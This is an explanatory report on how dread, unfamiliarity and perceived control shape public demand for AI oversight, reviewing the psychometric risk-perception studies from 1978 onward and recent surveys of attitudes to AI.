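# How dread and unfamiliarity shape public demand for AI oversight

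## How psychologists measure dread, unfamiliarity and control

Research on risk perception examines how people judge hazards and what they want done about them. The field grew in the 1970s as researchers tried to explain why the number of people a technology kills poorly predicts how strictly the public wants governments to regulate it. Motor vehicles were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, and nuclear power had killed hardly anyone by comparison. Yet *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounted how opponents of nuclear power were holding up the licensing and construction of new plants. Fear of radiation does not explain the difference, because diagnostic X-rays carry similar risks and people tend to underestimate them.

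*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared how four groups ranked thirty hazards from most to least risky, and found a large disagreement between experts and the other three. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth. Experts ranked it twentieth, below bicycles and swimming, but ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second.

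Mistakes about death rates cannot fully explain why laypeople and experts judge risk differently. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their respondents thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke actually killed about eleven times as many. But when researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, the answers were somewhat close to the technical estimates. When they asked the same people to judge "risk", the answers differed from both the experts' death counts and the respondents' own, so people evidently took the word to include something besides the number of deaths.

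Artificial intelligence is an extreme case of this puzzle because there are no annual death figures for AI catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or through systems acting against human wishes. AI oversight means rules and institutions outside the developer that test, restrict, slow or stop AI systems. People who want such oversight to prevent a catastrophe cannot be responding to a count of past deaths. The survey methods of the 1970s were an attempt to find out what else makes people want protection from a risk.

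### The 1978 survey

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the first attempt to measure which risks people accept in 1969, using economic data rather than questionnaires. Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people already lived with were the ones they accepted. Starr concluded from figures on common industries and activities that the public tolerates risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit.

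In a survey published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about risk. The survey founded the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on scales such as dread, newness and control, and researchers reduce the ratings to a few underlying factors. The respondents were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. They rated thirty hazards, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations, food colouring, surgery, skiing and power mowers. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, later repeated the survey with closely matched wording, so the procedure is easy to reconstruct. The instructions described the task as "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on legislation about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety.

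Respondents first judged either the risks or the benefits of thirty activities, but not both. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying from each activity and ranked the activities in order. They then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity twice as risky got 20. Those judging benefit ranked and scored the activities in the same way, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and welfare, and were told to ignore the risks.

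All respondents then judged each item's current risk. They could call it acceptable, or say how many times safer the activity would have to become or how many times riskier it could be allowed to get. This multiplier is the *risk adjustment factor*. Dividing perceived risk by it gives the level of risk a person would accept. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and a factor of 7.9, so the acceptable risk was about 6.3. These judgments are relevant to regulation because respondents were told that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice".

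Last came nine attributes, each on a seven-point scale:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily;
- whether death comes at once or later;
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk;
- how precisely science knows it;
- how far a person can avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence;
- whether the risk is new or old;
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers at once;
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction";
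- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The 1978 control question covers only what the exposed person can do while engaging in the activity. In a larger survey by the same group, the control scale covered whether proper action by anyone could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. An airline passenger has no control in the first sense but a good deal of protection in the second. This report uses *perceived controllability* for both senses, to mean how far people believe that they, or anyone, can prevent or limit a harm.

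The respondents thought half of the current risks were too high, 40 per cent were acceptable, and 10 per cent were lower than they needed to be. Perceived risk was not systematically related to perceived benefit. Acceptable risk rose somewhat with benefit, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups (a correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced (correlations of 0.75 and 0.66). Of the nine attributes, only gut-level dread and the likelihood of death correlated closely with perceived risk. Voluntariness, which Starr had heavily emphasized, hardly correlated with perceived risk (0.08), and neither did newness or control.

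### From nine attributes to two factors

Many of the nine attributes overlap. People who call a hazard new also tend to say that science understands it poorly. Factor analysis finds such overlaps and replaces a long list of ratings with a few composite scores. The table below uses invented hazards and numbers, and has only four attributes so that readers can check the sums. A higher number means more dread, more deaths at once, a newer risk, or a risk less known to science, depending on the attribute.

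| Invented hazard | Gut-level dread | Kills many at once | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital power station | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Mountain dam | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Synthetic sweetener | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Garden ladder | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The dread and many-deaths columns have a correlation of 0.92, as do the columns for newness and scientific ignorance. Correlations between columns from different pairs are all within 0.04 of zero. An analyst can therefore average each pair, reducing four numbers per hazard to two, and lose very little information. The power station then scores 6.5 on dread and 6.5 on unfamiliarity, the dam 6.5 and 1.5, the sweetener 1.5 and 6.5, and the ladder 1.5 on both. These two scores can serve as each hazard's coordinates on a map.

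An attribute's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between the two. In the invented table, gut-level dread has a loading of 0.98 on the dread average and zero on the other average. Squaring an attribute's loadings and adding the squares gives the share of its variation that the factors capture, here 96 per cent.

Real ratings are messier than those in the example, and the method weights the attributes unequally instead of taking plain averages. In the 1978 study, two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the nine attributes. The larger factor, with 59 per cent, reflected mainly voluntariness, newness, the two knowledge scales and control. Fischhoff and colleagues called it "technological risk"; later researchers call it "unknown risk", and this report's term "unfamiliarity" derives from it. The smaller factor, with 21 per cent, reflected mainly the likelihood of death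 (a loading of 0.91), followed by gut-level dread (0.60) and catastrophic potential (0.55). Fischhoff and colleagues called it "severity", and it was later renamed "dread risk".

Two of these loadings differ from the simpler account in later textbooks. Gut-level dread loaded slightly more on the unfamiliarity factor (0.67) than on the factor now named after it. In 1978, lack of control loaded heavily (0.83) on the factor for new, involuntary and poorly understood hazards, and only weakly (0.24) on the factor for deadly ones. Later surveys gave rise to the idea that dread and lack of control go together.

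### Slovic's map and the demand for regulation

The most influential of those surveys was much larger. In 1978 and 1979, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had 175 people rate 90 hazards on 18 characteristics, with new questions about threats to future generations and about whether the people who bear a risk also benefit. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), a short review in *Science*, brought the resulting map to a wide readership. The dread factor combines perceived lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The unfamiliarity factor describes hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that cause delayed harm, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well.

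Nuclear reactors, DNA technology (the genetic engineering of the time), radioactive waste and orbiting satellites all scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Nerve gas and large dams scored high on dread but were familiar. Microwave ovens and contraceptives were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers were neither.

Slovic bases his claim about regulation on this map. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the factor that matters most, the more people want its risks reduced and the more they want strict regulation to reduce them. Experts' judgments were much less closely related to a hazard's place on the map, and seemed to follow expected annual deaths.

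The evidence for the claim is thinner than its fame suggests. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* presents the regulation ratings as a chart, in which each hazard is a dot and a larger dot means a stronger desire for strict regulation. The pattern is visible, but the chart doesn't give separate figures for the contributions of dread and unfamiliarity. The closest figures come from a different analysis in the same work, covering 95 laypeople and the original thirty hazards, and they concern perceived risk rather than the desire for regulation. Perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with the desire for risk reduction, 0.71 with the likelihood of death, 0.68 with gut-level dread, 0.30 with catastrophic potential and 0.05 with familiarity.

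Dread was correlated with perceived risk, and perceived risk with demand for regulation. Those two correlations do not establish how strongly dread was correlated with demand for regulation. Still, the near-zero correlation for familiarity suggests that unfamiliarity predicted that demand less well than dread did. These figures do not show how large the difference was.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reached a similar conclusion when they reanalyzed the 90-hazard data in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*. They dropped six entries, such as terrorism and warfare, that are dangerous by design, and used regression to estimate what each characteristic contributed with the others held constant. Newer hazards were rated as more dreadful and riskier when newness was the only characteristic in the model. Once the model included threats to future generations, catastrophic potential and the other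 characteristics, newness had no statistically significant effect. People seem to mind novelty mostly because it tends to accompany these other characteristics. Gregory and Mendelsohn left control out of their model, reasoning that risk managers cannot change it.

Gregory and Mendelsohn found that expected deaths per year had a clear effect on perceived risk, second only to threats to future generations, but no detectable effect on dread. A regulator who makes a technology statistically safer may therefore lower its perceived risk without reducing dread. Hazards that gave people pleasure or brought economic gains scored lower on both perceived risk and dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn inferred that people subtract the benefits when they rate risk, even when told not to.

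Unfamiliarity becomes important after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to rate how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with a hazard's position on the dread factor and at 0.71 with its position on the unfamiliarity factor. The two factors together correlated at 0.92 with the ratings. In an earlier, smaller study, 21 women judged ten imaginary accidents. Some taught the public nothing new about the hazard, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people. Others were informative, such as a steering fault that killed three people in a new car model, because every car of that model might have the fault. The women worried more about the informative accidents and thought they deserved more public effort, regardless of how many people died. A very small accident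 can therefore make the public lose confidence in a technology that it dreads and does not understand.

### What the replications confirmed

Researchers have since applied the two factors to avian flu, genetically modified food and financial decisions, and have run versions of the survey in Norway, Hungary and South Korea. But nobody returned to the original list of thirty items for decades, until Fox-Glassman and Weber did in August 2013. Their sample was more varied than the original one, and consisted of 75 people across the United States who were recruited through Amazon's online labour market and passed attention checks.

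The 1978 results held up well. The ranking of the thirty hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the ranking by benefit at 0.91. Two factors again summarised the nine attributes, this time explaining 84 per cent of the variation. But the share explained by unfamiliarity fell from 59 to 47 per cent, while the share explained by dread rose from 21 to 37 per cent.

Between 1978 and 2013, control shifted from the unfamiliarity factor to the dread factor. Its loading on dread rose from 0.24 to 0.88 in absolute value, while its loading on unfamiliarity fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Gut-level dread, which had loaded on both factors in 1978, now loaded almost entirely on the dread factor. Both samples are too small for a formal test of the difference, as Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge, but the new pattern matches what Slovic and colleagues had found with their longer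 list of hazards. This matters for AI, whose critics warn of losing control, because Americans in 2013 grouped uncontrollable hazards with dreaded ones.

Nuclear power moved further on the map than any other item. In 1978 it scored very high on both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of thirty on unfamiliarity, but it still had the highest score for gut-level dread. Vaccinations and school football had become both more dreaded and less familiar, in football's case probably because of publicity about concussion.

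A hazard's position on the two factors explained about 60 per cent of the differences in perceived risk. Dread raised perceived risk, as expected, but unfamiliarity lowered it by about the same amount. The most likely reason is the choice of hazards. Respondents rated handguns, smoking, fire fighting, police work and motor vehicles among the riskiest items, and their dangers are well known. Whether unfamiliar hazards seem more or less risky than familiar ones depends a good deal on which familiar hazards a researcher includes.

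A list of hazards from the 1970s is clearly limited as a guide to new technology, so Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) set out to update it in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*. They had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including nine added to reflect contemporary worries such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Dread and unfamiliarity emerged again from the averaged ratings, so the structure does not depend only on the hazards that worried Oregonians in 1978.

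Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also had every participant rate both benefits and risks, and found a very strong inverse relation between the two. The two earlier surveys had found no such relation, but in those surveys separate groups had judged risks and benefits. When the same person judges both, a favourable or unfavourable feeling about the technology can affect both answers. This fits Gregory and Mendelsohn's suspicion that risk ratings are net of benefits.

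Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found only modest support for the two-factor structure when they analyzed individuals rather than averages, a problem that critics of the method have long raised. Slovic and colleagues had found the same problem in their own data. The more dreaded hazards seemed riskier when they compared hazards, but when they compared 95 people who had all rated nuclear power, those who felt more dread saw only somewhat more risk (a correlation of 0.24). The link between seeing more risk and wanting more of it removed was stronger, at 0.58 for nuclear power and 0.43 on average across the thirty hazards. Surveys about AI mostly compare people's views of one technology, so these smaller correlations between individuals' answers are a fairer benchmark for them.

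The finding most relevant to regulation replicated least well. In 1978 the hazards that people thought riskiest were also those whose risks they most wanted reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but judged that risk acceptable roughly as it was. They wanted skiing, which they rated well under half as risky, to become about seven to twelve times safer.

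Fox-Glassman and Weber offer some reasons why the demand for safety might have fallen. Many of the hazards had become less deadly, often because of regulation, and the share of risks that respondents called too high had dropped from half to about a quarter. People had also come to believe that science understood all thirty hazards well. These reasons don't quite explain the handgun result. Respondents agreed much less than in 1978 about how much safer things should be, and with 75 people, some of the odder multipliers may be noise. It is also possible that many Americans think handguns are very dangerous but still do not want the law to restrict them, in which case perceived risk and the demand for rules diverged for reasons that scales of dread and newness would not measure.

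## How much dread AI arouses

AI was not among the thirty hazards that people rated in 1978 and again in 2013, so neither survey shows where it falls on dread or unfamiliarity. Researchers often assign it a position anyway. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of American attitudes to AI and road safety, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. That description comes from theory, based partly on Slovic's work, rather than from respondents' ratings of AI. It may well be right, but Starr's emphasis on voluntariness also seemed reasonable until Fischhoff and colleagues collected ratings and found almost no correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk.

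### The Basel Risk Norms

The Basel Risk Norms, which include AI, were the largest collection of such ratings when they appeared. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, started with 10,351 English nouns and verbs and used human voters and language software to pick out words that could name a risk, large or small. This produced 1,004 entries, such as "vaccination", "nuclear energy" and "artificial intelligence". A sample of 1,506 people scored how risky or safe the entries were, from −100 to 100. Another sample of 2,360 people rated them on nine scales that closely follow the nine attributes of 1978.

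Hussain and colleagues do not report separate ratings for AI, nuclear energy or genetic modification in their article, but the full ratings are in a public data archive. The article therefore does not show whether respondents dreaded AI more than nuclear energy, or considered it newer or harder to control. The AI ratings would also be dated, because the survey ended on 10 October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT. They would be most useful as a baseline for a repeat survey.

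Hussain and colleagues used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to examine how the nine scales relate to each other. This method combines the scales into composite scores called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The first two components accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation, about the same as in 1978, but most of this came from the first. The second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth.

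The main component correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. It reflected gut-level dread and fatal consequences, as the classic theory predicts. But newness and whether the people exposed know the risk were related to this component at least as strongly as to the second, so they did not form a clean, separate unfamiliarity factor.

Dread and unfamiliarity overlap among the thousand Basel hazards, which weakens the idea that they work separately. They are independent axes on Slovic's map, where a hazard's newness doesn't predict how much people dread it. Because of the overlap, a researcher who finds that people consider AI both new and dreadful can't add the two together as separate causes of concern.

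The result partly reflects the method, which assigns as much of the variation as possible to the main component. The list of hazards probably matters too, because when hazards range from nearly harmless to deadly, most scales will mainly separate the mild ones from the terrible ones. Several of the smaller components were also related to perceived risk, so a single scale of badness would not be enough. Hussain and colleagues conclude that two factors may oversimplify how people see risk.

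*Public health crisis as a stress test* analyzed American perceptions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine measures did not always divide into dread and unfamiliarity. Whether they do for AI therefore needs to be checked.

### Risks and benefits in 71 scenarios

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed ratings of AI, though respondents did not compare it with other hazards. The study surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them based in Germany. Each participant judged a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, rating how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. Scores run from −100 to 100, with zero as neutral. The figures below come from this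 version; a later one, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| administers justice | −28.7 | −6.2 | 64.6 | 39.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
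| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 79.0 | 20.9 | 4.9 |
| keeps elderly people company in conversation | 34.0 | 65.4 | −5.9 | −23.1 |

The public gave misuse by criminals the highest risk score of all 71 statements. AI destroying humanity scored surprisingly low, below AI deciding whom to hire and dismiss (58.0) and about the same as AI that can optimise itself (43.0). Across all the statements, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were barely related (a correlation of 0.15, not distinguishable from zero), so the low score for extinction may not be due to people thinking it unlikely.

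Another explanation is that some respondents didn't take the statement about the destruction of humanity seriously, or chose answers near the middle without much thought. This seems likely because the public rated its benefit at −29.4 on average, on a scale that goes down to −100, while experts rated it at −76.0. The public's score is therefore a poor guide to how bad people think extinction would be. Their ratings of more ordinary scenarios are easier to believe.

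The public's average scores across all 71 statements were 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for overall evaluation. The experts' average scores were 19.3, 15.3 and −4.0. Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each person's overall evaluation depended on perceived risk and benefit. Benefit had about twice the weight of risk for the public and about three times for experts.

The public rated AI as fairly risky and slightly useless, so the larger weight on perceived benefit does not mean that people think AI does more good than harm. The weights describe how strongly a difference in each rating goes with a difference in the overall evaluation. Among the public, 10 more points of perceived benefit went with an evaluation about 7.0 points higher, and 10 more points of perceived risk went with one about 3.6 points lower.

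Risk accounts for most of the public's negative view of AI, even though benefit has the larger weight, because the average benefit rating was so close to neutral. The weight for each factor times its average rating gives its effect on the evaluation. Risk lowers the evaluation by 0.361 × 34.7, or about 12.5 points, and the slight lack of benefit lowers it by 0.703 × 5.2, or about 3.7 points. The equation's constant subtracts another 3.6, for a total of −19.8, which matches the observed average to within rounding.

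These calculations do not show what causes what, because a general liking or dislike of AI could produce all three ratings. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and the relation was weaker among experts (−0.30). Alhakami and Slovic reported the same inverse relation for other technologies in 1994, and Brauner and colleagues suggest it comes from people's desire to keep their judgments consistent. The questions also did not cover regulation, and a person might want strict rules for a technology that seems both useful and dangerous.

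### What Americans worry about

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes an American study from October 2025 in which 403 people rated 16 worries about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). AI misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job losses were fourth and autonomous weapons sixth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities and might escape control, was thirteenth. The possibility that AI systems suffer was last.

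Superintelligence ranked low, but the average respondent was still more than "somewhat concerned" about it, and about every other item except AI suffering. Its thirteenth place is approximate, because many of the averages in the middle of the list were too close together to rank with confidence. The top three worries, however, scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve. As in Germany, familiar kinds of misuse worried people more than the most catastrophic outcome. This does not necessarily mean that one concern displaces another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found in 2025 that people confronted with apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats.

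People who were very worried about one item also tended to be worried about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This factor in the American data describes differences between people, whereas the main component in the Basel data describes differences between hazards, so the two results do not confirm each other. When someone tells a poll that they are worried about superintelligence, their answer probably reflects, in part, a general unease about AI that would also show up in a question about plagiarism or chatbot romances.

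Reading a longer description of each worry raised average concern across the 16 worries by only 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. About half of the respondents read only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the others also read the longer description, which gave examples. The description of superintelligence included the possibility of it ending all life on Earth. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views, or may have been too concerned already for the descriptions to add much.

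### Fear of AI in human occupations

People's reactions to AI vary widely with what it is doing, but the psychometric paradigm treats AI as a single hazard with one position on its map. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) argue that AI differs from nuclear power or genetically modified food because it can take over roles that only humans used to fill. They propose that reactions vary because people compare the human qualities a role needs with the qualities they think AI could have, and fear AI in roles where it seems to fall short.

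The study tested this on 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. Participants rated how much doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists need each of eight traits, including warmth, fairness and intelligence, and then how much AI could have those traits at its full potential. Finally, they scored their fear of AI in each occupation from 0 to 100.

Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges aroused the most or second-most fear in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second-least in 17. In the German ratings, the public likewise saw far more risk in AI administering justice than in AI diagnosing illness. A single dread score for "AI" would hide these differences between countries and between uses.

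The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. Fear was only about one point lower for each additional trait that a participant thought AI could match, and the number of matching traits explained just 0.4 per cent of the variation between individual answers. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, the number of matching traits explained 40 per cent of the variation, but only 15 per cent once they allowed for some occupations arousing more fear than others everywhere. The model also predicted substantially less fear of AI judges than participants reported. Something other than missing human traits must explain much of that fear, and the classic attributes could contribute. A defendant, for example, has little control over a verdict and may suffer severely from a mistake. Dong and colleagues did not measure those attributes, so their study cannot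 show which account predicts fear better.

### Why averages predict so much better than individuals

The gap between 0.4 and 40 per cent illustrates an old complaint about the psychometric paradigm. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He was also unimpressed by the many successful replications, because almost all of them used the same method, which he considered misleading.

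In the Basel data, the nine scales together explained 81.8 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues repeatedly fitted their equation to some of the hazards and tested it on others, so the figure is not a result of fitting the equation to noise. The figure and Sjöberg's objection can both be correct, because the figure describes average ratings and the objection concerns individuals.

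In this invented example, four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7 for dread and perceived risk. Each cell lists dread first.

| | Ferry | Gas plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 3 | 6, 4 | 7, 5 |
| Ben | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Cleo | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Dev | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Average** | **3, 3** | **4, 4** | **5, 5** |

In the bottom row, the correlation between average dread and average perceived risk is 1, so dread explains 100 per cent of the variation between the averages. When the twelve individual pairs of ratings are pooled instead, the correlation falls to 0.25, and dread explains only about 6 per cent of the variation (0.25 squared). Among the four people's ratings of the reactor alone, the correlation is zero. For example, Ana dreads the reactor much more than Ben does, but they see the same risk in it.

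Averaging produces the perfect correlation because it cancels out personal differences. Ana's high dread offsets Ben's low dread, and Cleo's high risk ratings offset Dev's low ones. Only the differences between the hazards remain, and all four people agree about those. With hundreds of raters per hazard, personal differences cancel out almost completely.

Real data show the same pattern. Among the 95 people who rated nuclear power for Slovic and colleagues, dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.24, so dread explained about 6 per cent of the variation in their risk ratings. In the Basel study, the people who rated each hazard on the nine scales were not the people who rated its riskiness, so the 81.8 per cent figure cannot describe individuals.

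Averages are appropriate for explaining why a public wants stricter rules for nuclear power than for X-rays, but they don't explain well why one citizen wants strict AI oversight and a neighbour does not. Sjöberg's objection is valid for that second kind of question.

The Basel study also partly answers the complaint about relying on one method. Hussain and colleagues used a large collection of free associations, in which people see a word and write down whatever comes to mind. From these they computed a numerical profile of each word's meaning. The profiles explained 74.9 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk without any questions about dread or control. Adding them to the nine classic scales raised the share explained from 81.8 to 91.0 per cent, largely because of the words' emotional associations and how common the words are. So the scales capture most, but not all, of what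 predicts average perceived risk.

### Stated concern and felt fear

None of these studies measured how often people feel afraid of AI. On the Basel dread scale, respondents judged whether a risk is one that people can think about calmly or "one that they have great dread for". They could answer based on how they thought other people felt, without feeling any dread themselves.

People may overestimate how much others fear AI. Dong and colleagues also asked participants how afraid most people in their country were of AI in each occupation. Participants seemed to start from their own fear and adjust it slightly upwards, and most overestimated the national average. Offering half of the British and South Korean participants a reward for accuracy did not significantly improve their estimates. If people answering dread scales overestimate others' dread in the same way, the scales will exaggerate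 how much dread people feel.

The Clearer Thinking survey found a similar gap, with 55 per cent of respondents highly concerned about AI's effects on society but only 35 per cent highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves than for society, compared with 43 per cent who were more concerned for society. Much of the concern that pollsters record is therefore a judgment about what AI will do to the country, and people can make that judgment without feeling personally threatened.

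Newer research measures feelings more directly than questions about society do. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) combined several validated measures of AI anxiety into one survey because they considered the existing evidence fragmented. Such measures still depend on what people report when a researcher raises the subject, and a one-off survey cannot track how often the feeling arises in ordinary life. Asking people at random moments during the day what was on their minds would be a better test.

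In 2024, few British adults thought of AI unprompted, even when asked about human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked them to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without offering a list that might have suggested AI. An estimated 9 per cent named AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 per cent for pandemics. AI has advanced a great deal since that survey, so more people might name it now.

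Support for rules does not seem to require a bleak view of AI. In a survey of Americans that Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities published in 2023, people generally expected more benefit than harm from AI. According to Brauner and colleagues, a significant share still supported regulation to reduce its risks.

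## Perceived loss of control and the demand for outside oversight

People who expect AI to do more good than harm may still want it regulated if they doubt that anyone has it under control. But people who tell a pollster that AI is out of control may mean different things. Some may mean that they cannot control their own exposure to it, for example when a bank or an employer uses AI to make decisions about them. Others may mean that the companies developing AI cannot control it, or that nobody could, whatever powers a government had.

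These beliefs should affect the demand for a regulator differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone thinks an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and can do nothing about it personally. If they expect the developer to cut the chance to 5 per cent unaided, a regulator can remove at most 5 more percentage points. If they think the developer cannot reduce the risk but a regulator could cut it to 5 per cent, the regulator can remove 15 points. If they think nobody could reduce the risk, they should expect no benefit from a regulator, however dreadful the harm.

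People who think AI is beyond their own control, or beyond its developers' control, have a reason to want an outside body to step in. People who think nobody could control a very advanced AI once it exists have a strong reason to want a ban if they believe governments could stop companies from building it. Giving up makes sense only if they think nobody can stop its development.

The control scales of the 1970s don't separate these beliefs well, because their questions covered control by the people exposed to a hazard or by anyone at all, but never by a technology's makers specifically.

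### Why people without control lean on institutions

People can want a regulator for the practical reason that it would reduce a risk. Compensatory control theory adds an emotional motive. It holds that people who lack personal control lean on powerful institutions, such as a government or a church, to feel that the world is not random. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in three steps. Losing personal control threatens people's belief that the world is orderly. They respond by strengthening their belief in some source of order, often one outside themselves. Once the world seems predictable again, they recover enough sense of control to pursue their own goals.

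Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008), in *God and the government*, reported three experiments in which lowering people's sense of personal control made them defend external systems more strongly. In data from many countries, they also found that people with less personal control tended to support more government control. *The Faith Trap* (2008), a blog post on Econlib, suggested that this could create a vicious circle in which bad policies leave people with less control and so increase their faith in government.

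Part of this evidence has since weakened. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated the religious experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening participants' sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *God and the government*. The replication did not test support for government, which is what matters for AI, but its failure is a reason for caution about that finding too. Most of the research also comes from Western countries, and Gibbs and colleagues argue that low personal control may be less threatening in cultures where people see themselves mainly as members of a group.

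If the theory is right, people who feel powerless over AI should turn to a government agency only when they think it is on their side. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) lists several ways people restore a sense of control. One is to side with an external system, but they must perceive that system as acting on their behalf.

### Trust, knowledge and control across 33 risks

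If people who lack control over a hazard depend on the authorities, their trust in those authorities should strongly affect how risky the hazard seems to them. An older, influential account held that the effect of trust depends on knowledge rather than control. In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported a survey in which 90 American students rated 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit in a hazard, but only when they felt they knew little about it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's explanation was that people who lack knowledge of their own rely on those they trust.

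Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the 2000 survey using almost the same questions, with 1,070 people and 33 risks, giving 35,310 ratings. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States. The researchers preregistered the replication, committing in advance to a hypothesis and a way of testing it.

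The result was the reverse of the original. One standard deviation more trust was associated with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk among people who felt they knew little about a risk, and 0.18 less among people who felt knowledgeable. For perceived benefit, knowledge made no detectable difference. Pauer and colleagues found the same pattern for perceived risk when they used only the original 25 hazards and when they used the original statistical method. The 2000 finding may have been a fluke of a small sample, or the internet may have changed how people use their trust in authorities, but a single new survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

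Pauer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with personal control in place of knowledge. They had asked participants whether they had more or less control over each risk than they wanted. Participants felt the greatest lack of control over nuclear weapons, climate change and asteroid impacts. Trust predicted perceived risk somewhat better among people who wanted more control (0.13) than among those who did not (0.10). This fits compensatory control theory, since people who can't protect themselves have more reason to care whether the authorities are competent.

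This second result is exploratory. The preregistration included a plan to examine when knowledge or control matter but did not specify the test, and researchers who can choose among many tests after seeing the data will sometimes find a pattern by chance. The difference between 0.13 and 0.10 is also small. It appeared mainly for risks that people often met in their own lives and disappeared for those they rarely met, so it is hard to apply to AI catastrophic risk, which nobody has experienced. AI was not among the 33 risks, and Pauer and colleagues measured how risky things seemed, not whether people wanted them regulated.

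### Fear of uncontrollable AI and the wish for stricter rules

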